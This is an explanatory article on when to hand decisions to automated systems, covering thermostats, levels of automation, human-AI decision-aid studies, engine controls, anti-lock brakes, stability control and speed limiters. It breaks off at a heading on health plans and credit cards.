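# When to hand decisions to automated systems, and when human control makes outcomes worse

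## What does it mean to hand a decision to an automated system?

Handing a decision to an automated system means letting a device or program make a decision that a person used to make or could make. For example, an engine computer sets a car's mixture of fuel and air, a payroll system moves part of each month's wages into a pension, and an insulin pump adjusts a diabetic's dose overnight. Some of these systems do the job better than a person would. Others do it worse, or do it well until something unusual happens, and a person who can step in can make the result better or worse. It is hard to tell which of these is happening, because the answer depends on exactly what the person handed over and what one compares the result with.

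Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, broadly defines an automated system in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018) as one that does, partly or fully, a job that a human operator did before or conceivably could do. He points out that this includes the unmanned balloons full of explosives that Austria used against Venice in 1849. The system doesn't have to be sophisticated, so a room thermostat is a good enough example to start from.

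A person sets a thermostat to a target, say 20 degrees. The thermostat measures the air temperature, compares it with the target, starts the boiler if the room is too cold, stops it once the room is warm enough, and then measures again. Each action changes the next measurement, so the thermostat can correct errors as they arise. Engineers call this feedback, and engineers at Caltech describe the loop of sensing, computation and actuation (moving something in the world) as the central concept in control. An automated controller is any device that measures a process, compares the measurement with a target and acts on the difference without a person's approval.

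A boiler on a timer runs from six to eight every morning, in a frost or a heatwave, because the timer doesn't measure the room's temperature. A thermostat does, and this feedback lets it hold the room near a target temperature while doors open and shut, the weather changes and visitors come and go, which *ECE 486 Control Systems*, an introductory engineering course at the University of Illinois, lists as disturbances in its first lecture. The thermostat needs no data on doors, weather or visitors because it responds only to their combined effect on the gap between the measured temperature and the target. A simple thermostat that only switches on and off lets the room drift slightly above and below the target, and better ones reduce the drift by supplying heat in proportion to the gap.

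Suppose a guest arrives shivering with flu, and the host switches the boiler on by hand although the room is already at 20 degrees. This is an override, in which a person replaces the machine's decision with their own in a particular case. Turning the thermostat up to 22 for the rest of the winter is not an override, because the host changes the target but still accepts the thermostat's decisions about how to meet it.

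### Choosing the goal and carrying it out

The thermostat's owner still decides how warm the room should be, but no longer decides when the boiler should run. Most delegation to machines works this way. The National Research Council, reporting on a 1983 workshop of nine specialists, calls it supervisory control: a person sets the initial conditions, receives information and makes occasional adjustments, while a computer closes the control loop in between. The council compares the person to a manager whose staff translate general directives into detailed actions. It adds that such a system can never be completely closed, since the supervisor must still be able to set subgoals.

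Handing over the execution of a decision does not protect against a bad goal. A thermostat holds a wasteful 27 degrees as precisely as a sensible 20, and the workshop's report similarly warns that supervisory control remains vulnerable to errors in the human supervisor's decisions. When an automated system produces a bad result, it is therefore worth checking whether the system missed its target or the target itself was wrong.

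The other is that a user who gives up the goal usually hands it to another person. For example, an employer picks the default savings rate for a pension plan, meaning the rate that applies unless the employee changes it. The payroll software only carries out that choice. An employee who resents this arrangement is objecting to the employer's choice, so more accurate software would not resolve the complaint.

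The line between goal and execution is not always this clear. The instruction "twenty degrees" needs no interpretation, but with "keep my savings reasonably safe", whoever writes the program has to decide what "reasonably" means. The vaguer the instruction, the more of the real decision is made during execution.

### Four arrangements

A person and a machine can divide the work of any single decision in four basic ways. The person can act alone. The machine can advise, as a decision aid, while the person decides. The machine can act, but the person can overrule it. Or the machine can act alone.

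These four arrangements condense the ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people steer underwater vehicles from a distance. The levels run from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. The table matches these levels to the four arrangements, but the match is rough near the top because levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much the computer tells the person after it has acted.

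| Arrangement | Example with a boiler | What happens if the person does nothing | Level in Sheridan and Verplank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | Someone feels cold and switches the boiler on | The boiler stays off | 1 |
| The machine advises, the person decides | A display recommends heating and someone presses the switch | The boiler stays off | 2 to 5 |
| The machine acts, the person may overrule it | An ordinary thermostat with a manual switch | The thermostat runs the boiler | 6 and 7 |
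| The machine alone | A locked thermostat in an office corridor | The thermostat runs the boiler | 8 to 10 |

The third column matters because people get tired, distracted and busy. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. An attentive supervisor has much the same power at both levels, but one who has stopped paying attention blocks everything at level 5 and lets everything through at level 6. Ito explains in the National Academy of Engineering volume that operators of military drones call it "management by consent" when the system waits for approval, and "management by exemption" when it starts to act and the operator can override it. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) makes the same distinction for software that builds statistical models, between a system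 that suggests settings for a human to approve or change and one that runs by itself while a human can intervene at any time.

People often describe both as having a human in the loop, which is a useful broad term for cases where a person must approve, or may change, each automated decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for people who take an active part in the system's operating cycle. It describes supervisors who intervene only when necessary as "on the loop", and people who determine the system's high-level functioning as "in command". By these definitions, the thermostat's owner is always in command, but is in the loop only on the evening when the guest has flu.

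Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, dislikes the whole idea of a ladder. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, and he proposes to measure the two separately and, for complex and poorly understood tasks, to aim high on both. He accepts that some tasks belong at the extremes. Airbags, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes leave no time for anyone to intervene, while people ride bicycles and play the piano for the satisfaction of doing it themselves. (Sheridan, he reports, later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the ten levels.)

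The objection is a good one because controlling the goal is different from controlling how it is carried out. A thermostat gives its owner full control of the temperature but almost no control over when the boiler runs, and no single number captures both. Still, when a person and a machine disagree about a particular case, one of the two answers has to stand, and the four arrangements specify whose.

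In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) stress that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it. Someone who used to light the boiler now watches a device that lights it. Watching is a different skill, so a person who was good at the old job may not be good at the new one.

### Two yardsticks for the same result

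Suppose a person working alone gets 70 per cent of a set of yes-or-no cases right, a machine working alone gets 85 per cent, and the person using the machine as a decision aid gets 80 per cent. The combination does better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. These figures are invented, but the pattern is common.

People can agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether the combination succeeded, because they may use different standards. Augmentation means that the person with the machine does better than the person alone. The combination meets that standard, since 80 is higher than the person's 70. Synergy means that the person with the machine does better than either of them alone, and the combination falls short of this because 80 is lower than the machine's 85.

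Which yardstick to use depends on which options are available. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review that pools the results of 106 experiments, point out that augmentation, meaning improvement over the person working alone, is a sensible measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. If the law requires a doctor's signature, the machine cannot decide alone at 85 per cent accuracy, and the choice is between the doctor alone at 70 and the doctor with the machine at 80. Where the machine could act alone, involving the person adds five errors in every hundred cases. That may be acceptable, but somebody should be able to say what benefit justifies it. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, note that a person with a more accurate adviser can improve simply by always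 following the advice, which raises the question of why the person is there at all, ethics and law aside.

If the person and the machine make their mistakes independently, they will disagree in about 36 cases out of 100. The machine will be right in roughly 25 of those and the person in roughly 11. Someone who always knew which to believe would reach about 95 per cent accuracy, which is why people hope the pair will do better than either alone. But a person who overrides the machine in 11 of the 36 disagreements, without knowing which ones to choose, will on average correct about 3 errors and introduce about 8, so accuracy falls from 85 to 80 per cent. Overriding the machine improves accuracy only when the person has some way of telling its bad answers from its good ones.

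Experiments have produced both patterns. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone got 55 per cent right, the AI system alone 73 per cent, and people with the system's advice 69 per cent, which is augmentation without synergy. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people alone got 81 per cent right, the AI system again 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent, which is synergy.

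Researchers pool experiments that measure different things by converting each result into an effect size. The one used here, Hedges' g, is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for small samples. The units cancel, so results from a study that counts correct diagnoses and one that times a writing task are on the same scale.

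On that scale, Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation of +0.64 and synergy of −0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, +0.64 means that the average person with AI help performed about as well as someone at the 74th percentile of people without it. The negative synergy means that humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the result provides a lot of evidence about machines that advise and little about machines that act unless a human overrides them.

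The pattern has held up with generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for it in *AutoAnalysis* and found augmentation of +0.53 and synergy of −0.35. These figures call for some caution because AI agents did nearly all of the searching and data extraction, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains from AI help, so the augmentation figure may be too high. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI system working alone. The rest can be used to measure augmentation, but not whether the person added anything to what the AI could do alone.

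The synergy figures may also be too pessimistic. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 included feedback on whether participants' answers were correct. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, so most participants had little chance to learn when the machine was wrong. Synergy was +0.12 in the conditions with feedback and −0.17 in those without. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no experiment deliberately varied the feedback, so this is only a promising lead.

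### Intermediate measures and final outcomes

All of these numbers are intermediate measures of performance on a task, such as correct answers, minutes taken or the quality of a text. Final outcomes are what people ultimately care about, such as deaths or money. A system can do well on an intermediate measure and still produce a poor final outcome. The thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor, while the occupants care about their comfort and the heating bill. If the sensor is in a draughty hall, the thermostat can hit its target all winter and leave the bedrooms stifling.

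The pooled experiments share this weakness. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 analysis that putting gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality on a common scale does not make them equivalent in practice. They also acknowledge that their estimates do not establish longer-term effects on outcomes such as learning or skill retention, so people who do better with a machine today could still be worse at the job in five years.

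Accuracy can be misleading when some errors are far more harmful than others. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) give radiology and bail decisions as examples, and argue that including people may be worthwhile, even when the machine is more accurate on average, if they reduce the number of rare and very harmful errors.

In the invented example, the machine is 85 per cent accurate and a person using its help is 80 per cent accurate, but which of them does less harm can depend on a single case. Suppose one of the hundred cases is a tumour, and missing it does as much harm as 50 ordinary errors. If the machine misses the tumour and the person catches it, the machine's 15 errors do 64 units of harm and the person's 20 errors do 20. If the machine finds the tumour and the person overrides it, the machine's errors do 15 units of harm and the person's do 69.

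The same problem arises with brakes. Engineers can measure stopping distance on a test track in an afternoon, but finding out whether shorter stopping distances reduce road deaths takes years of accident records. The answer may depend on how people drive once they have better brakes.

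## Do automatic engine and brake controls do better than drivers?

An engine computer sets the fuel and spark for every firing far better than a driver could. On a test track, anti-lock brakes stop a car straighter than locked wheels do, and usually sooner, but American crash records show almost no effect on the number of fatal crashes. Stability control, a later system that steadies a skidding car without any action by the driver, has cut some kinds of fatal crash by more than half.

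### What the engine computer took over

To start a car on a cold morning in the 1960s, a driver pulled out a dashboard knob called the choke. The knob closed a flap in the carburettor, the device that mixed petrol into the air going to the engine, which let in less air and made the mixture richer in fuel. A cold engine needs a richer mixture because much of the petrol stays liquid on the cold metal instead of vaporising and burning. The driver pushed the knob back in as the engine warmed up, judging the moment by ear. Pushing it in too early stalled the engine, and forgetting to push it in wasted petrol and covered the spark plugs in soot.

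Drivers once set the spark timing as well, and the Ford Model T had a lever for it on the steering column. In most later cars, a distributor controlled the timing. Its spinning arm passed current to each spark plug in turn, while small weights and a vacuum device adjusted the timing to suit the engine's speed and load. The distributor followed a fixed rule and could not detect whether the result was good. So the engine computer took over the other job from a person, but it took over spark timing from a cruder machine.

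An engine runs too fast for a driver to control each firing. In a four-stroke engine each cylinder fires once every two turns of the crankshaft, so a four-cylinder engine fires twice per turn. At 3,000 revolutions a minute, or 50 a second, it fires every 10 milliseconds, so a driver who takes a second to react misses 100 firings.

The computer aims for about 14.7 kilograms of air to one of petrol, which provides just enough oxygen to burn all the fuel. (Petrol containing 10 per cent ethanol needs slightly less air, about 14.1 to 1.) It first calculates how much petrol to inject by dividing the mass of air flowing in, measured by a sensor in the intake, by 14.7. A cylinder that draws in 250 milligrams of air needs 17 milligrams of petrol, so the computer opens an electric valve, the injector, for the few milliseconds needed to spray that in.

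The computer also checks the resulting mixture, because sensors drift, injectors clog and petrol varies. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust produces a high voltage when almost no oxygen is left, which means too much fuel, and a low voltage when some is left over, which means too little. The computer slightly shortens or lengthens the next injections and reads the sensor again. The mixture fluctuates around the target, much as room temperature does with a simple thermostat.

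A driver might well prefer a different ratio, since slightly more fuel gives more power and slightly less takes the car further on a litre. Manufacturers settled on 14.7 parts of air to one of fuel, by mass, mainly because of the catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust gases. The converter has to add oxygen to carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel while removing it from nitrogen oxides, and it does both well only within about one per cent of that ratio. Slightly too much air lets nitrogen oxides through, and slightly too much fuel lets through carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel. A driver working a choke could not notice an error that small.

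The target changes with circumstances. The oxygen sensor works only when it is hot, so for a short time after a cold start the computer relies on its calculation alone. At full throttle, many engines run rich on purpose, for power and to keep the exhaust cooler. The manufacturer's engineers write these exceptions, and the computer applies them exactly, even when they are bad. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to control emissions fully only during official tests.

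An engine's spark has to come before the piston reaches the top of its stroke because the flame takes roughly two milliseconds to spread through the cylinder. At 3,000 revolutions a minute, the crankshaft turns 36 degrees in that time, and at higher speeds the spark has to come earlier still. A late spark wastes fuel, while one that comes too early can cause knock, in which part of the mixture explodes by itself before the flame arrives. Knock can wreck a piston, but the best timing often lies close to the point where it begins.

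Knock makes the engine block vibrate at a characteristic frequency, which a sensor bolted to the block detects. The computer then delays the spark by a few degrees and moves it forward again in small steps. This lets the engine run close to its limit on whatever petrol is in the tank. Before such sensors, engineers had to leave a safety margin for the worst petrol a customer might buy.

In many airliners, a system called full authority digital engine control runs the jet engines. "Full authority" means that the pilot has no manual mode. The pilot moves a lever to request a level of thrust, and the computer meters the fuel, adjusts the movable vanes inside the compressor, and keeps shaft speeds and temperatures within limits. If the whole system fails, the engine loses power.

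A manual backup would offer little protection. A pilot metering fuel by hand could overheat the turbine or upset the airflow through the compressor within seconds, and the backup's extra parts could develop faults. Engineers instead build the computer with two channels, each able to run the engine, and an airliner can keep flying if one engine stops. The pilot still chooses the thrust and can shut an engine down.

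### How anti-lock brakes work

A tyre grips because it slips a little against the road. Engineers measure slip as the difference between the car's speed and the speed at which the wheel is rolling, divided by the car's speed. If the car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and the wheel is rolling at 85, the slip is 15 per cent. A wheel that has stopped turning while the car is still moving has a slip of 100 per cent.

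On most hard surfaces, braking grip climbs steeply as slip rises from zero, peaks at around 10 to 20 per cent slip, and then declines. Beyond the peak, the road turns the wheel with less force than the brake applies to stop it. The wheel slows, which raises the slip and reduces grip further, and it locks in a fraction of a second. A locked wheel has almost no sideways grip, which the driver needs for steering. A car with locked front wheels keeps going straight however far the driver turns the steering wheel, and one with locked rear wheels can spin.

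An anti-lock controller is designed to keep each wheel near its peak grip. A sensor measures the wheel's speed, and when that speed drops faster than the car could be slowing, the controller releases the brake on that wheel. As the wheel picks up speed again, the controller briefly holds the brake pressure steady, then raises it until the wheel is about to lock. It repeats this cycle many times a second while the driver keeps a foot hard on the pedal. A skilled driver can imitate the cycle by easing off as the tyres begin to slide, but one pedal controls all four wheels, which may be on different surfaces.

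The driver decides to brake, but the machine alone controls how hard each wheel brakes, and the driver cannot override it during a stop.

### The test track

Between 1988 and 1991 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, tested 14 vehicles with four-wheel anti-lock brake systems (ABS) at its track in Ohio. Test drivers stamped on the brakes with the system on and with it off, in empty and fully loaded vehicles, on surfaces from dry concrete to gravel. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) summarises the results. LTVs are light trucks and vans, including pickups and sport utility vehicles.

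In 494 straight-line stops with anti-lock brakes on, no vehicle yawed, or began to rotate away from its direction of travel. With the system off, vehicles yawed in about half of the matching stops. The worst surface was wet Jennite, a slippery road sealant, where they yawed in 72 of 88 stops and by more than 45 degrees in 11 of them. Every vehicle with four-wheel anti-lock brakes also steered around a curve or into another lane during a panic stop on a wet surface.

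Stopping distances improved less consistently. The median stop was 5 per cent shorter on dry concrete and 14 per cent shorter on wet asphalt or concrete. On gravel it was 28 per cent longer, because wheels that keep turning don't pile up the wedge of stones that helps to slow a car when its wheels lock. Loose snow has a similar effect. Many buyers thought shorter stops were the system's only purpose, and NHTSA had to tell them that its main benefits were stability and steering.

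These tests compare anti-lock brakes with locked wheels, which fairly represent braking by a panicking driver but not by an expert who eases off the pedal at the right moment. The drivers using the anti-lock brakes, however, were experts who knew to press hard and steer gently, and none of the tests began with the car already sliding. Kahane and Dang point out that an ordinary driver in a panic may press the pedal too lightly or steer too sharply.

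### The crash record

Surprisingly, the first crash figures for antilock brakes showed gains and losses that roughly cancelled out. Kahane's *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars* (1994) found that cars with antilock brakes had 24 per cent fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads and 27 per cent fewer with pedestrians and cyclists, but 28 per cent more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road and overturned or hit something such as a tree.

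Those were early cars with inexperienced owners, so Kahane and Dang repeated the analysis with records for 1995 to 2007. They took 60 car models in which anti-lock brakes went from rare to common or the reverse, and compared the two model years before the change with the two after it. On average, 7 per cent of cars had anti-lock brakes in the model years when they were rare, and 88 per cent in the years when they were common. The records covered 38,251 cars in fatal crashes.

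Raw crash counts would mislead if people drove one group of cars more than the other. Kahane and Dang therefore measured other crashes against a control group that better brakes could hardly have prevented, such as those in which another vehicle hit a car standing still. Cars mostly without the system had 4,784 fatal run-off-road crashes and 5,467 control crashes, a ratio of 0.875. Cars mostly with it had 5,435 and 5,808, a ratio of 0.936, which is 7 per cent higher. The increase becomes 9 per cent when scaled up to compare no cars having the system with all cars having it.

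Kahane and Dang corrected the counts for air bags, which many models gained at about the same time as anti-lock brakes. Without the correction, lives saved by air bags would have been counted as saved by the brakes. They also left out three sporty models, the Chevrolet Camaro, Pontiac Firebird and Ford Mustang, because their drivers run off the road so often that including them could have distorted the comparison.

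The table gives Kahane and Dang's estimates for cars. A minus sign means fewer crashes with anti-lock brakes.

| Kind of crash | Fatal crashes, all roads | Fatal crashes, wet, snowy or icy roads | All crashes, all roads | All crashes, wet, snowy or icy roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | −1% | +1% | −6% | −16% |
| Car runs off the road | +9% | +34% | +1% | +13% |
| Car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | 0% | +8% | +8% |
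| Driver at fault in a collision with another vehicle | −4% | −12% | −17% | −37% |

Chance alone could account for the changes of 1 and 4 per cent in the two fatal-crash columns. The 9 per cent rise in fatal run-off-road crashes is less likely to be due to chance, with a plausible range of 3 to 15 per cent. Light trucks showed a similar overall pattern, with 8 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds and no clear change in fatal ones.

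Of every 1,000 fatal crash involvements among cars without anti-lock brakes, about 250 would be run-off-road crashes, 90 would involve pedestrians, cyclists or animals, and 320 would be collisions in which the car's driver was at fault. The percentages in the table imply that anti-lock brakes would lead to roughly 22 more run-off-road crashes, 11 fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or animals, and 13 fewer at-fault collisions. These changes nearly cancel out, so a driver with anti-lock brakes is about as likely to be in a fatal crash as one without them, but the crash is more likely to involve running off the road.

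The system was still worth having, though mainly because it prevented damage and minor injuries, not the deaths that track tests had suggested it would prevent. Kahane and Dang estimated that it added about $382 to the price of a vehicle, or $6.5 billion a year across all American sales, and saved between $6.0 billion and $7.6 billion in damage and minor injuries. They describe this as an informal assessment, and it omits repairs and the fuel needed to carry the extra weight.

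### Why did cars with better brakes run off the road more often?

Pedal misuse was an obvious possible explanation. Many people had learned to pump the brakes on a slippery road, which defeats an anti-lock system, and others took their foot off in alarm when the pedal began to shudder. In a national telephone survey (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*), many drivers did not know what the system did. About 65 per cent of those who drove a car with anti-lock brakes had received no instruction in using them, and 18 per cent of all respondents did not know whether their car had them.

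From 1995, NHTSA, manufacturers and insurers taught drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer" with antilock brakes. The excess of fatal run-off-road crashes then shrank from 28 per cent to 9 per cent, as one would expect if misuse had caused much of the excess. But the campaign was national, so there is no untaught group for comparison, and Kahane and Dang accept that better technology or chance could explain part of the fall. They suggest that some drivers may still not know how to use the system, or have hardly ever practised, since it rarely comes on during a car's life.

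The researchers also tested whether people drive faster when they trust their brakes, since a closed-course experiment that Mazzae and colleagues review had suggested they might. In that experiment, drivers who heard about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and practised hard stops with them later drove faster than drivers with ordinary brakes, but those who heard the explanation without practising did not.

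To see whether this happened on real roads, Mazzae and colleagues used laser speed guns and video cameras on overpasses above four Ohio highways, and matched number plates to vehicle records to find out which cars had the system. They got usable data on 7,464 vehicles. Those with anti-lock brakes averaged 69.9 miles an hour and those without averaged 69.5, a difference that chance could easily produce. Their table of faster vehicles lists statistically significant results for brake type at cut-offs of 66 to 69 miles an hour, but the text reports none. The table's columns may be mislabelled, because they show no effect from wet or dry road surface, which did affect speed overall.

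Even if the result is right, it covers only daylight driving on highways with a 65 mile-an-hour limit, mostly on straight stretches. Cars run off the road on bends, at night and in the rain, and drivers can take more risks without driving faster, for instance by following too closely. The study makes it unlikely that average drivers speed up much because of their brakes, but it provides little evidence about the minority who take the most risks.

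Drinking does not seem to explain the early increase. In a 2002 analysis, the economists Harless and Hoffer found that the increase was almost confined to drivers who had been drinking. Kahane and Dang re-examined this with a longer record, and their first test showed a 54 per cent rise for drinkers and none for anyone else. But that result depended on a control group of only 272 drinking drivers in one set of cars and 205 in the other. When they used the much larger control group of all drivers and looked at wet, snowy and icy roads, where the brakes matter most, the rise was 26 per cent for drinkers and 23 per cent for non-drinkers.

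Kahane and Dang found that fatal run-off-road crashes on slippery roads were more common with anti-lock brakes in each of the four groups of cars they compared, by between 21 and 39 per cent. The groups were General Motors cars that gained the system by 1993, other makers' cars that gained it by then, models that gained it later, and models that lost it when manufacturers made it optional. In the last group the newer cars were the ones without anti-lock brakes, so any general improvement in cars over time should have favoured them.

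The remaining explanation is steering. With ordinary brakes, a driver who brakes hard and turns the wheel sharply keeps going straight, because the front wheels have locked. With anti-lock brakes the car turns, and may leave the road. On a wet surface even moderate steering may exceed the tyres' grip, because braking has already used most of it. The crashes that increased most were those in which a car hit a fixed object sideways, usually because it was already rotating. These rose by 30 per cent on all roads and 85 per cent on slippery ones.

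Many light trucks first had anti-lock brakes on the rear wheels only. These brakes keep the truck from spinning but do not let the driver steer during a panic stop. Fatal run-off-road crashes did not increase with that system. When manufacturers switched to four-wheel systems, which preserve steering, run-off-road crashes usually went up.

NHTSA's tests seriously weaken the steering explanation, though. The agency surprised drivers with a sudden obstacle, both in a driving simulator and on a track. Some drivers steered too much, but few left the road. On a dry track, where the obstacle was a polystyrene car that shot out after 15 minutes of ordinary driving, 69 per cent of participants did not brake hard enough to lock the wheels or set off the anti-lock system. Such weak braking helps to explain why anti-lock brakes bring smaller benefits on real roads than on the track, but not why cars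 with them should do worse than cars without.

Steering still seems to explain the crash pattern best, perhaps along with some pedal misuse, but no experiment has reproduced the harm. Kahane and Dang used 13 years of records and concluded that the cause was unknown.

### Stability control

Anti-lock brakes work only when the driver presses the brake pedal. Electronic stability control uses the same wheel sensors and the same ability to brake one wheel at a time, but it can brake without the driver pressing the pedal. It also measures the steering wheel's angle, the car's sideways acceleration and how quickly the car is turning. From the steering angle and the speed, it calculates how quickly the car should be turning and compares this with the actual rate.

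If the front tyres slide, the car turns too little, and the controller typically brakes the rear wheel on the inside of the bend to turn the car more sharply. If the back swings out, the car turns too much, and braking the outside front wheel straightens it. The controller can also reduce engine power. This takes a fraction of a second, and drivers often don't notice it.

Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, used much the same before-and-after method on fatal crashes. Cars without stability control had 353 fatal rollovers and 1,437 comparison crashes, while cars with it had 98 and 986. Relative to the comparison crashes, fatal rollovers fell by 59.5 per cent in cars, with a plausible range of 49 to 68 per cent, and by 74 per cent in light trucks. Kahane left out models that had gained air-bag curtains for rollovers at the same time,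 because the curtains would have saved some of the same people.

Other single-vehicle crashes, excluding those involving pedestrians and cyclists, fell by 31 per cent in cars and 46 per cent in light trucks. Collisions with other vehicles in which the driver was at fault fell by 16 per cent in both. Stability control had no clear effect on pedestrian and cyclist deaths, which makes sense because most drivers who hit a pedestrian have not lost control. The largest reductions were in the types of crash that stability control should prevent, which is a good reason to believe that it caused them.

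These figures already reflect any change in how people drive, including any extra crashes among drivers who took bends faster because they trusted the system, and fatal crashes still fell sharply. Stability control also more than offsets the rise in fatal run-off-road crashes that anti-lock brakes seem to cause. Kahane and Dang combined their estimate of that rise, 9 per cent, with an earlier estimate that stability control cuts these crashes by 36 per cent. Multiplying 1.09 by 0.64 gives 0.70, so a car with both systems should have about 30 per cent fewer of these crashes than a car with neither.

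More recent work points the same way, although less precisely. Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, looked at police-reported crashes of every severity from 2013 to 2015 and found that stability control reduced the risk of a single-vehicle rollover by 47.7 per cent. The range is wide, from 16 to 67 per cent, and she had to drop more than half of the vehicles because nobody had recorded their speed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has done its own studies. IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* (2016) puts the reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes at about half. (ESC is the usual abbreviation for electronic stability control.)

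Lives saved can only be estimated, because nobody can count the people who did not die. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) starts from the 1,411 people who died in 2015 in single-vehicle crashes of cars with stability control as standard. If the system prevents 37.8 per cent of such deaths, Kahane's figure for all single-vehicle crashes of this kind, then the 1,411 are the remaining 62.2 per cent of about 2,268 deaths expected without it, and it saved the other 857 people. Adding light trucks gives 1,949 lives saved in 2015 and about 7,000 over five years. These totals would rise or fall with the 2014 estimates.

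Anti-lock brakes and stability control both use fast controllers and good sensors, and stability control includes anti-lock braking. Their results most likely differ because of how much each leaves to the driver. Anti-lock brakes let the driver steer during a panic stop, but the benefit depends on how well the driver does so. Stability control needs only the steering angle, which it uses to work out where the driver wants to go.

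### Speed limiters

Most drivers are happy to let a machine keep their wheels from locking, but many want to drive faster than the speed limit. It therefore matters a lot whether drivers can override a speed limiter.

New cars in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance, which reads the limit from road signs or a digital map and either warns the driver or eases off the accelerator. The driver can overrule it by pressing the accelerator or switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. Heavy lorries in the EU have a limiter that the driver cannot overrule, which holds them to 90 kilometres an hour. That limiter is simple and dependable, but it does not slow a lorry travelling at 80 past a school.

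Around 2000, Oliver Carsten and colleagues at the University of Leeds estimated for the British government how crashes would change if every vehicle had a limiter tied to the local speed limit. They predicted that a display showing the limit would cut fatal crashes by about 18 per cent, and a limiter drivers could overrule by about 19 per cent. A limiter they could not overrule would cut them by about 37 per cent, or 59 per cent if it also lowered the limit in bad weather and heavy traffic. If these predictions are right, a limiter prevents about half as many fatal crashes when drivers can overrule it, only slightly more than a display would.

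All four figures are modelled. The researchers predicted how fast people would drive with each system, then used the statistical relation between speed and crashes to estimate the effect. No country has put compulsory limiters of this kind in all its cars, so there is no crash record to check the predictions against, and the experience with anti-lock brakes is a reason for caution. The reasoning for limiters involves fewer steps, though, because a lower speed reduces the force of a crash whatever the driver does next, whereas the benefit of being able to steer during a panic stop depends on where the driver steers.

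In road trials by the Leeds group, drivers sped less in cars with a limiter that they could overrule, but the limiter did least for the drivers who most needed it because they were more inclined to overrule it. For lorries, researchers at Virginia Tech compared the crash records of American haulage fleets and found that those with active limiters had roughly half the rate of crashes that a limiter might prevent. However, firms that limit their lorries may also hire more carefully and maintain their brakes better, so some of the difference may not be due to limiters.

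There are good reasons to let drivers override a speed limiter. A camera can misread a sign on a parallel road, a map can be out of date, and a car stuck at 30 on a motorway endangers everyone behind it. A driver halfway through overtaking may also need a few seconds of extra speed. But the same override lets a driver speed because they are late for work. A system can treat a locked wheel as a mistake, but it can't determine from speed alone whether a driver has a good reason to go fast.

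### What makes these tasks suit a machine

The most obvious advantage of automatic controls is speed. There are only 10 milliseconds for each firing of the engine, and a fraction of a second before a wheel locks, so there is no time to consult a person. Speed is a reason to automate only when the task requires it, and a decision that allows a week for thought needs some other reason to be automated.

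Good sensors matter as much. The oxygen sensor responds to almost exactly what the catalytic converter needs, and a wheel sensor can show that a wheel is about to lock before the driver could feel it. Even so, what these sensors measure can differ from what the driver wants. On gravel, an anti-lock controller prevents the wheels from locking, as designed, but this lengthens the stopping distance by 28 per cent. The sensors measure how the wheels are turning, which can't show that locked wheels would have stopped the car sooner. The gap is far wider for a driverless car, which has to judge whether a pedestrian on the kerb is about to step out.

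People also have to agree on the goal before they hand a decision to an automatic system. Hardly anyone wants an engine to knock or a car to spin, so few drivers want to prevent these things by hand. Drivers do disagree with speed limits, and better sensors would not settle that dispute, which is about how much risk a driver may impose on others to save time.

Finally, these controllers get constant feedback. If an injection is slightly too large, the oxygen sensor detects it almost at once and the computer corrects the next few. No single decision matters much, because another follows within milliseconds. The crash record of anti-lock brakes could stay puzzling for so long, even though the brakes themselves worked well, because the controller gets feedback on the wheels but not on deaths. Many of the choices people make give feedback only slowly. Someone who saves too little for retirement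 may not find out for thirty years, when it is too late to correct it.

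## How well do people choose in everyday life?

Small mistakes with money can go unnoticed for decades. If someone invests 10,000 in a fund that earns 5 per cent a year, it grows to 43,219 after 30 years. If the fund charges an annual fee of one percentage point, the money grows at 4 per cent and reaches only 32,434, about a quarter less. After the first year the gap is only 100 out of 10,500, which is easy to mistake for a market movement, and no later statement shows the 10,785 missing at the end.

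People make many everyday choices by themselves and never learn how well they chose. To measure how often people choose badly, economists have to allow for differences in taste, since buying an expensive coat is not a mistake if the buyer likes it. The clearest evidence therefore comes from choices in which one option costs less whatever the person prefers.

### Health plans and credit cards

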